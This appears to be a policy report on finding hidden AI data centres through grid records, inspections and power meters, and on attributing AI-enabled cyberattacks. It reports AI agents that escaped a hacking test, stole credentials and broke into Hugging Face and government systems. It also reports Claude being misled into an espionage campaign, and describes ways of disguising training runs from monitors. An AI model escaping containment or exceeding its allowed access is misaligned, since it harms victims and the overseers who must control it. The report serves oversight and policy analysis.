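About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of them use much more power by day than at night, whereas a training run uses power steadily around the clock. This difference shows in the load factor (average use divided by peak use), which is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training site.

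In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the sample were representative, about 3,700 American buildings of that size would have a load factor that high, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical grower's lamps drew 20 to 32 kilowatts and that 3,000 to 4,800 growers were stealing power. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, had been recording 430 to 594 thefts a year.

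BC Hydro then installed smart meters, which record customers' use at least hourly, and analysed the readings for signs of theft. Later it also used about 9,000 measuring points to compare the power flowing into each local line with the total on the customers' meters. An unexplained gap suggested theft on that line, and field crews went to look for the illegal connection.

BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%, but an opposition critic disputed the utility's numbers at the time. The line-by-line comparison cannot explain most of the drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the comparison started only in 2015. Parshall discloses that AI produced the paper's appendices, which contain most of the detail on this case, but they cite public documents that others can check.

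The case is only a partial model for finding data centres, because comparing the two totals reveals only stolen electricity. A secret data centre that pays its bills adds the same amount to both. BC Hydro also had a financial reason to investigate, whereas a utility has no reason to investigate a large paying customer unless a regulator tells it to.

Sensors on the grid might detect a site without anyone reading customers' meters. To test this, Parshall added the simulated load of a 16-chip site to real recordings from the California Institute of Technology. At the meter for a single building, software detected the site switching on in at least 98% of trials. At the campus's main supply, where the total load was about twenty times as large, it did no better than chance. Sensors therefore need to be fairly close to the site, so a country would need a great many.

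A hidden data centre is harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that a screen of electricity records would miss a data centre that used less than a fifth of the metered power. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide a 16-chip cluster, and inspectors would have to visit some of them to find out whether any contained one.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about power records, because a 100-kilowatt load looks much like that of a vast number of ordinary businesses. But they ask whether the records can identify one particular site, while Parshall relies on cooperative utilities to narrow the search and then on inspectors, who need to find only one site out of many.

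### How many places would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose there are *m* secret sites among *N* candidates, and inspectors visit *k* candidates at random. Each secret site has a *k/N* chance of receiving a visit, so it escapes with probability 1 − *k/N*. The chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *k/N*)^*m*. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives:

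*k* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

With 130 secret sites among 100,000 candidates, inspectors need about 2,300 visits, or 2.3% of the candidates, for a 95% chance of finding at least one (0.05^(1/130) is about 0.977). On average, three of those visits would reach a secret site. The search takes fairly few visits because inspectors need to find only one of the 130 sites.

The result depends heavily on the number of secret sites. For 100,000 candidates, the formula gives:

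| Secret sites | Visits for a 95% chance | The same, if half of visits miss a site that is there | Visits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 440,000 | 99,000 |
| 13 | 20,600 | 41,200 | 29,800 |
| 130 | 2,300 | 4,600 | 3,500 |
| 1,300 | 230 | 460 | 350 |

The 440,000 visits for a single site include several visits to each candidate. Even that figure is optimistic, because a site well hidden on one visit is probably well hidden on the next.

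Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations would need about 130 sites of 16 chips to finish within two years. With an estimated 235,000 candidate sites, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits over the two years, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out roughly 30,000 inspections a year, so the programme would be large but not unreasonable.

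The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. At that slower pace, a longer run would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. At today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months. To finish that quickly, the cheat would need more than five times as many sites, which would make each visit more likely to succeed. Inspectors would need fewer visits but have less time to make them, so the number needed per year would stay about the same.

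Some of Parshall's other assumptions favour the inspectors. To reach the figure of 2,650 visits a year, Parshall assumes that a visit to a secret site always exposes it and that electricity records always reveal a site using more than a fifth of its host's power. But a simple screen that Parshall tested missed about 17–26% of such sites. With those misses, and with visits that succeed only half the time, inspectors would need about 10,000 visits a year. Separately, if they did not know how large the secret sites were, they would need about 6,700 visits a year even if every visit succeeded.

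Random inspections work much less well for smaller training runs. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 13 sites, which raises the number of visits required to about 24,000 a year. The draft treaty from which Parshall takes the 16-chip threshold bans training runs above 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, two sites could complete a run of that size within two years, and inspectors would have to visit about 78% of the candidates to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random inspections therefore could not enforce the treaty's limit, though they could help enforce a higher one.

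Larger data centres are easier to find because fewer places can supply them. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide a cluster of 2,048 chips, and that about fifty could hide one of 20,000. Inspectors could visit all fifty, most of which are well-documented plants such as refineries and steel mills.

If investigators find one site, its equipment, internet connections and staff might lead them to the rest of the network, but the other 129 sites could keep working in the meantime. The risk of discovery also deters a cheat only if the penalty is large enough. In the simple model Parshall uses, a 95% chance of getting caught deters a rational cheat unless success is worth at least nineteen times the penalty. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might value success that highly.

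Challenge inspections, unlike random visits, start from a suspicion. A satellite image, a supplier's invoice or an informant can reduce 100,000 candidate sites to one, which random visits could not do. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. Random visits would still be useful alongside them because they can be made without a tip or an accusation.

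### Is a declared site doing what its owner declared?

Once governments know about a site, they can measure it directly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to tell from a power meter whether an operator that claims only to answer users' requests is secretly training a model.

The method relies on the regular power cycle of a large training run. Thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and then calculate again, so power use rises and falls about once a second. A facility that answers users' requests has a much less regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. The frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency often loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and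 gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

On simulated power data, a computer program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Inspectors could attach the meter to existing cables without having to trust the chips or the people who run them.

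Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a training run, and the program still detected nearly all the runs under most of them. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but after a full day the program had detected 87% of the runs that used it. In a small experiment with a real language model, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. An increase that large would be expensive for a frontier developer, but nobody knows whether it would be as large at frontier scale.

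The detection results all come from simulations, which is their main weakness. The model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of ordinary use themselves and have not checked it against real data. They plan to test the method on many chips at once with an external meter. The 96% figure shows that the idea is promising, but not yet that inspectors can rely on it.

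Inspectors also cannot tell from the meter which model a facility is training or how large the training run is. If an agreement allowed small training runs, inspectors would need other evidence to distinguish them from forbidden ones. Some data centres may install equipment that smooths their power use to protect the grid, and inspectors would then need another meter closer to the chips.

### False alarms and privacy

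With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, an innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results over time and raise an alarm only when the evidence is much stronger. In 2,000 simulated days without forbidden training, this produced three false alarms. Real facilities could produce more, because some power-management hardware and some legitimate computing, such as processing requests in large batches, have a regular rhythm. Inspectors would need to learn each site's normal pattern.

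False alarms would be a far larger problem across a whole national grid. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines. If a detector on each gave one false alarm a day, inspectors would face six million a month. Parshall estimates that the false-alarm rate would have to be millions of times lower to produce only one a month nationwide, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

Simple checks of monthly bills produce fewer alarms, but still many. Parshall's screen flags any meter that shows electricity use rising by at least 20% and staying up for six months. With no secret site present, it flagged 17 of 804 meters. At that rate, it would flag about 26,000 of the 1.22 million American accounts that use at least as much power as a 16-chip site. A new freezer or an extra shift could explain many of these increases.

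After an alarm, inspectors should therefore question the owner before making accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose penalties. This protects innocent owners, but it also gives guilty ones time to respond.

Electricity records can reveal when people are at home and how a factory operates. On 90 occasions, Sacramento's municipal utility sent the police lists of customers with high electricity use. According to court filings in a lawsuit against the utility, the threshold for being listed fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. A search that starts with large data centres could likewise spread to smaller customers and other purposes.

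A search for AI sites could mostly exclude homes, since even a 16-chip site uses as much power as 20 households. American law also protects businesses from searches less than it protects homes. Even so, in the example with 100,000 candidates, nearly all of the 2,300 visits would be to businesses that had done nothing wrong. Governments could limit the intrusion by leaving electricity records with the utility and giving inspectors only a list of addresses, though someone would then need to check the utility's work.

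At declared facilities, power meters are less intrusive than many alternatives because they do not record a model's weights, training data or users' requests. Network taps reveal much more about the computations being run, so AI companies would want strong guarantees that inspectors could not copy their secrets.

### Which methods need the host state's consent?

| Method | Does it need the host state's consent? | What it can find |
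|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes, for access to airspace | Similar sites, in more detail |
| Supplier records | Not when the supplier is abroad | Mainly large purchases |
| Informants | A formal programme does; a defector does not | Any site whose staff talk |
| National intelligence | No | Unknown from public evidence |
| Grid and meter records | Yes | Unusual loads, down to about 26 kilowatts |
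| Inspections | Yes | Any size, if inspectors reach the right place |
| Meters at declared facilities | Yes | Hidden training at a known site |

The methods that work best on small sites mostly need the host state's help. This is a minor obstacle when the hidden actor is a private group and the government wants to find it, because the government can order utilities to hand over records and can send inspectors to the addresses that stand out. Parshall's results apply to this case because they assume that the grid data are trustworthy.

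When the government itself runs the secret project, it can falsify the records or refuse access. Other countries then have to rely on satellites, foreign suppliers, defectors and spies. These methods have a reasonable chance of exposing a very large project but cannot be relied on to find small sites. An agreement could give foreign inspectors the right to install their own meters on the grid, but the government would have to consent to that too.

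Even a powerful government that is trying to find hidden computing can miss a lot of it. In 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. University of Cambridge data showed that China's share of Bitcoin computing fell to almost nothing in August, then rose to 22.3% in September. The researchers interpreted the rebound as evidence of substantial underground mining. Bitcoin miners can work independently with small machines, so they are harder to find than a single large AI project, but they are a fair comparison for many small AI sites.

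Another gap is off-grid power, because grid records do not cover electricity that a site generates for itself. Parshall leaves this case for future research. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it may become common in the United States as policy encourages data centres to supply their own power. A large site would still release heat that satellites might detect. It would also need generating equipment and usually fuel, which suppliers could report. A small site would leave much fainter traces, so inspectors would again have to rely on someone disclosing it.

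## Can governments establish who is behind an AI-enabled attack?

Governments can often work out who carried out a cyberattack, but they usually take months, and they tend to be surer about which machine was used than about the person or state behind it. AI removes some of the clues they have relied on but adds a new one, the records that a model's provider keeps. In July 2026, such records helped two companies identify an unknown attacker as a group of AI agents that one of them was testing, within eleven days of the attacker's first known move.

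### The machine, the operator and the sponsor

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herb Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, distinguishes between identifying the machine that sent an attack, the person who operated that machine, and the party ultimately responsible. Investigators can identify one without identifying the others. For example, they may trace an attack to a hijacked computer in another country without learning who controlled it, or police may catch a hacker without learning whether that person worked for a state, for a gang or alone.

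Dutch officers got all three answers in April 2018, when they caught four Russians in a car park beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The men's car had equipment in the boot for intercepting the organisation's wireless network. One of them had a receipt for a taxi to a Moscow airport from a street next to a base of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Investigators rarely get such evidence, and most start with only what the attacker left on the victim's network.

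### How investigators build a case

Governments begin with technical traces such as log entries, malicious files, the commands the attacker typed and the order of the attacker's actions. They compare these with earlier attacks, because groups reuse code and habits. The comparison can mislead if attackers plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a clue pointing to North Korean hackers, but the security company Kaspersky showed that it was forged. American prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the attack.

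Investigators can next examine the servers, domain names and accounts the attacker used. Somebody registered and paid for these, so investigators can ask hosting companies for customer records and trace cryptocurrency payments. Here too, an attacker can pass as someone else. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that the Russian group Turla had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers. A victim who traced one of Turla's attacks only as far as those servers would have blamed Iran.

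Intelligence agencies can sometimes watch the attackers directly. According to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, the Netherlands broke into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014 and gained control of a security camera near the room where its members worked. Dutch officers could then compare the members' faces with those of known Russian spies, which they could not have done using only evidence from a victim's server.

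Analysts also consider motive, though this is weak evidence alone because several states usually want the same secrets. They then state whether their confidence is high, moderate or low. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in 2018, reserves high confidence for cases with no reasonable alternative explanation. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but a circumstantial case for another culprit is still possible. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points to one culprit but large gaps remain.

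Naming the culprit in public is a political choice. Ministers may stay silent to protect a source or a trade negotiation, or make an accusation with moderate confidence because an election is near. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in their influential 2015 article *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree, and that how far a government gets depends partly on how much time and effort it thinks the case deserves.

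### What AI takes away, and what it adds

An attacker's working hours used to be a useful clue to where it was based. When the security company FireEye studied malware from the Russian group APT28 in 2014, it found that the group had compiled about 89% of the samples between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time. A process running around the clock would compile only about 42% of its files in those ten hours. One file is weak evidence of a Moscow working day, but the same pattern across dozens of files is strong evidence. AI agents can work at any hour, so an attacker who hands the job to them loses this pattern without trying to hide it.

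Investigators can also learn less from an attacker's writing and coding style. A language model can write fluent phishing emails and tidy code for a Russian speaker or a Brazilian teenager, and it can add comments in Farsi on request. A skilled attack used to suggest a well-funded state, but Anthropic no longer trusts that inference.

However, the developer of a closed model holds records that can reveal an attacker's intent, which investigators otherwise have to guess. A victim sees only what the attacker did, while the developer may also have the attacker's instructions to the model and records of failed attempts. These records may still lead only to another victim, as the stolen Anthropic key would have done. An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no such records with its developer.

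AI also speeds up investigations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The commercially hosted models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A government that wants fast attribution should arrange access to a suitable model before it needs one.

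### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who the attacker was, or whether they had used an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. The best clue was that the attacker's software appeared to come from a tool for security research.

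The attack came from OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and searched for the test's solutions. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | During an earlier training run, an OpenAI agent uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credential |
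| 27 June, 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises alarms about agents on its internal network |
| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test reach the internet |
| 9 July | First action against Hugging Face that the company later recovered |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, attacker unknown |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
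| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The day of detection is less certain. Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday 11 July.

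OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of its data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference gave 16 July. Two or three days after the contact, an alarm about odd activity on OpenAI's own network led its staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

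Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account in its own investigation. These three independent matches made another explanation unlikely, and they were better evidence than most governments publish. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

Even then, it took longer to establish exactly what the agents had done than who was responsible. The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the two companies' first accounts differed materially on how the agents got in.

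OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. After the alarm on 27 June, its on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the second alarm, OpenAI took the affected system offline, then resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet.

### What outsiders found later

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour, and they published 91 pages in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They were not asked to examine anything the agents had done in May.

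In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent Hugging Face's servers strangely formatted files as early as 13 May, in what looked like a search for weaknesses. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne and another at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reviewed his evidence and agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that neither the researchers nor OpenAI found any link between the May probing and the July break-in. OpenAI had disclosed one credential theft from 13 May, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described.

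In a more worrying case from the same report, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. So a model developer can hold the records that would identify the source of an attack and still not know that its own AI was responsible. Somebody has to search those records, which is much easier once a victim or researcher can say what to look for.

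### What governments did

The FBI knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that Hugging Face had already reported it to the bureau when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. But by OpenAI's account, the two companies identified the source between themselves. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), so it may have been tracing the source privately too.

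The government's visible response came afterwards. A White House official said on 23 July that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). In August fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026).

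The order to preserve records was probably the most useful of these steps, because investigators cannot reconstruct logs that a company has deleted. The other steps depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* criticises this dependence and urges Congress to find out whether the company had any rules for reporting such incidents to victims and the authorities.

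A coordinated programme could have helped only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Hugging Face could then have sent the server name, the outside account and a coded list of the stolen credentials to a common contact point, and every large developer could have compared them with its own records. OpenAI might have found the match on 16 or 17 July, three or four days sooner. The time saved is modest because both companies are based in the United States and were willing to talk. It would be greater if the victim were in Jakarta and had no one to contact.

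A few days can matter a lot to the victim. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that the law may require a victim to notify clients and regulators before it knows whether it faces a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. Identification also let OpenAI act on the cause. The company began shutting down the hacking test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July.

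OpenAI also made attribution easier in this case by admitting what it had done. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing would have found the name of an American company's server and could reasonably have concluded that the United States had attacked them. They would have identified the machine and the organisation correctly but misjudged the intent. American officials could explain through the new US–China incident channel, but they would still have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, probably by showing it logs that OpenAI would rather keep secret.

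Identifying who is behind an attack also does not settle who should pay for the damage. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains that existing law may offer no clear answer when an AI agent breaks into a system and no human intended it to.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The main earlier case involved deliberate attackers, and there is much less public evidence of who they were. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it had detected in mid-September. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

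Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The operators had told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so victims would have found little distinctive code to compare with earlier attacks. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

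Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign. It described the stages of the campaign and how the work was split between Claude and its operators, but it did not publish the evidence linking the accounts to China. It also left out the network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders normally use to check for the same intruder.

Security researchers quickly objected to the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, complained that it lacked technical indicators and said that existing defences already caught the techniques it described. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that the story was good advertising for Anthropic, because it made Claude look powerful and the company look vigilant.

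The Hugging Face case has weakened the doubts about autonomy, because the agents there carried out a more difficult intrusion with nobody directing them. The complaint about attribution still stands. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, since a full explanation would show the next group which mistakes to avoid, and it says it coordinated with the authorities. But outsiders have to take the word of a company with a commercial interest in the story. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, two companies with different interests held separate evidence that agreed.

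A government could close much of this gap without publishing everything. It could inspect Anthropic's records, compare them with its own intelligence and the victims' logs, and say publicly how confident it was. Its assessment would be more credible if other governments had done the same.

### What more governments add

Other governments help most when they bring their own evidence. The Dutch passed what they had learned about Cozy Bear to the United States, which helped the Americans fight off an attack on the State Department. To use invented numbers, suppose investigators have two equally likely suspects, and one agency has evidence that is four times as likely if the first suspect is guilty as if the second is. That evidence raises the probability that the first suspect is guilty from 50% to 80%. Equally strong evidence from a second agency with a separate source raises it to 94%. If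 other agencies have only read the first agency's report, their agreement leaves the probability at 80%.

An accusation can still be more credible to the public when many governments sign it, because each stakes its reputation on it. This works best if some of them have something to lose by signing. Acting together also gives sanctions more reach. After the LockBit investigation, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia jointly imposed sanctions on LockBit's administrator, so he could not avoid them by moving his money from one of those countries to another.

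The price is time. The table gives the interval between five attacks and the first public accusation by several governments.

| Attack | Began or became known | Several governments blamed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, which locked computers worldwide | 12 May 2017 | North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya, which spread worldwide from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | Russia, 15 February 2018 | Almost 8 months |
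| Websites and broadcasters in Georgia | 28 October 2019 | Russia, 20 February 2020 | Almost 4 months |
| Microsoft Exchange email servers | 2 March 2021 | China, 19 July 2021 | 4½ months |
| Viasat's satellite network | 24 February 2022 | Russia, 10 May 2022 | 2½ months |

The later cases were quicker, but five cases are too few to show a trend, and Russia was an obvious suspect for an attack on Ukraine's communications on the day it invaded. Even ten weeks is much longer than the weekend it took agents to get through Hugging Face's systems. Collective penalties can take longer still. The European Union, which needed every member state to agree, imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, about three years after WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the attacks they punished. In *Attribution: A Major Challenge for EU Cyber Sanctions*, Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze blamed much of the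 EU's slowness on its dependence on member states, which have very unequal abilities and are reluctant to share intelligence.

Governments that want a common statement also have to settle for what the most cautious member will accept. In the Microsoft Exchange case, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed China's Ministry of State Security. The European Union said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory and urged Beijing to deal with it. NATO acknowledged that some of its members had blamed China. They issued these statements on the same day to show unity, but Beijing could see from the differences who was unwilling to go further.

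A coalition can avoid some of this delay by letting members publicly accuse the attacker when they are ready, without waiting for the others. Governments could also publish technical warnings within days and make the accusation later, because the warnings don't require agreement on who was responsible.

### Does joint naming deter attackers?

The evidence that naming attackers deters them is weak, and it gives little support to naming without further action. The most hopeful case involved a single government, which also threatened sanctions. The United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage in May 2014, and in 2015 it signalled that it was preparing sanctions. That September, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain. FireEye's 2016 report *Red Line Drawn* tracked 72 groups suspected of working from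 China and found a sharp fall in their successful intrusions.

The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Exposure and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces may both have contributed to it, and some of the groups may have become harder to detect. The fall did not last, and in late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms of the agreement.

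Joint statements have not had an obvious effect either. After governments accused China over the Microsoft Exchange attack in 2021, Western agencies exposed further Chinese campaigns. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries jointly warned about one that targeted telecommunications companies. Russia also continued its attacks after the statements about NotPetya and Georgia. This does not prove that naming attackers failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. Governments also tend to name a rival when its attacks are getting worse, which would make naming look useless even if it helped a little.

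*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and receives only an uncertain signal about which one struck. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then have less to fear and attack more as well. Better attribution usually helps deterrence, but detecting more attacks whose author is hard to identify can weaken it. Insisting on too much certainty before acting can also weaken deterrence, because attackers learn that the defender seldom acts.

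Both warnings apply to AI. Cheap, capable agents increase the number of plausible suspects, which makes each one less suspect. A coalition that waits until its most cautious member is convinced demands a great deal of certainty. However, the model assumes that attackers weigh the risk of punishment, and OpenAI's agents were not in a position to do so. Naming the developer in such a case can only deter developers from being careless.

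In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Florian Egloff and Max Smeets argue that governments publicly name attackers for several purposes and should not assume that doing so is always wise. A public accusation can justify sanctions, establish what a government considers unacceptable and prompt other victims to check their networks. These benefits are more dependable than deterrence, but the last comes mainly from the technical detail that Anthropic left out.

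### Should an independent body decide?

Several groups have proposed that outside experts, rather than governments, should attribute cyberattacks. In 2016 Microsoft suggested an organisation of technical experts modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year later *Stateless Attribution*, a Microsoft-funded report by John Davis and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out a fuller plan. It proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of experts from companies and universities, which would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence and methods. Governments could not be members, so that nobody could dismiss the findings as one state's propaganda. Milton Mueller and colleagues at Georgia Tech have also argued for a network of independent researchers.

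Such a body would help small countries most, since they cannot investigate a sophisticated attack alone and may not want to rely on the United States or China. Independent researchers can also find things that the responsible company has missed, as they did when they traced the May probing and the RubyGems activity to OpenAI.

The usual objection is that the best evidence is secret. A consortium without spies would not have had access to the camera near Cozy Bear's offices. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to give such material to a body that promises to publish its evidence, and originator control would often prevent them from passing on what they had received from an ally. Powerful states also like to decide for themselves whether and when to accuse somebody, and the accused may reject the consortium's finding anyway.

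The OPCW's experience suggests that these objections are serious but not decisive. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators had no access to the sites and no help from the Syrian government, but in April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Syria and Russia dismissed the report, but a year later the members acted on the finding and suspended Syria's voting rights. However, the investigators' report came three years after the attacks.

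When an attack uses a closed AI model, much of the evidence is in the records of a few companies. A body of this kind could examine those records without help from intelligence agencies, an advantage that was not part of the RAND plan. It would need a legal right to see the records and to choose which dates to examine, unlike the reviewers whom OpenAI limited to a single week in July. Only the developers' home governments can grant that right, and for most of the leading closed models that means the United States. For attacks that use open-weight models, the body would have to rely on the victim's logs and whatever the intelligence agencies were willing to share, as under the RAND plan.

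## What must governments tell one another, and when does another member add more risk than protection?

Intelligence agencies hold much of the best evidence about undisclosed actors, and they share it reluctantly. Their reluctance is reasonable, because every government that learns a secret can leak it as well as act on it. A coordinated programme must therefore decide what its members tell one another and how many of them should know the most sensitive facts.

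### Six kinds of information

To find hidden actors and identify unattributed ones, governments would need to exchange six kinds of information. The table ranks them by how much they would help and by how much harm a leak would do, with 1 as the highest. The ranking is based on judgement.

| Information | Example | Usefulness | Harm from a leak | What a leak would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators | Server names, network addresses, file fingerprints | 1 | 6 | The attacker changes servers |
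| Suspicious customers | A cloud client with a false identity | 2 | 3 | Warns a guilty customer or smears an innocent one |
| Suspect sites | A building with unexplained cooling | 3 | 1 | The owner moves the chips and hunts for the informant |
| Chip movements | Serial numbers and customs records | 4 | 4 | Smugglers learn which routes officials watch |
| Incidents | The date, victim and method of a break-in | 5 | 5 | Embarrasses the victim and may reveal an unrepaired flaw |
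| Model test results | Scores on hacking or biology tests | 6 | 2 | Little, unless the test material leaks too |

Of the information governments can share, attack indicators offer the most protection relative to the risk. In the Hugging Face case, a server name, an outside account and some stolen credentials identified the source. An attacker who learned that defenders had these clues could do little except change servers and passwords. The clues go out of date quickly, so governments should share them widely and at once.

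The locations of suspect sites are much harder to share. An address can replace a hopeless search with a single inspection. But if it leaks, the owner can clear the building and then look for the informant, who may be imprisoned or killed.

The order would change with the actor. Against a gang that rents its chips, a customer's name is far more useful than information about any building. Model test results are the least useful because they don't identify anyone. The scores are mostly harmless to share, but the test material behind them could help an attacker.

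Governments can sometimes use each other's secret information without exchanging it. In a technique called private set intersection, two governments each encrypt a list, such as a list of cloud customers they suspect, and a joint calculation reveals only the names that appear on both. This works for specific identifiers such as names and serial numbers, but not for vaguer information such as a suspicion about a building.

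### Originator control

Governments often share secret intelligence under originator control, a rule that lets the state that supplied it decide who else may see or use it. If the United States tells Britain about a suspect data centre on these terms, Britain cannot tell Germany or show the evidence to an inspector without US permission.

The rule makes some sharing possible, because an agency often won't send a report if doing so means losing control of it. But the rule causes more trouble as a programme grows. An analyst in Berlin may hold half of a case and never learn that an analyst in London holds the other half, because the London analyst is not free to mention it.

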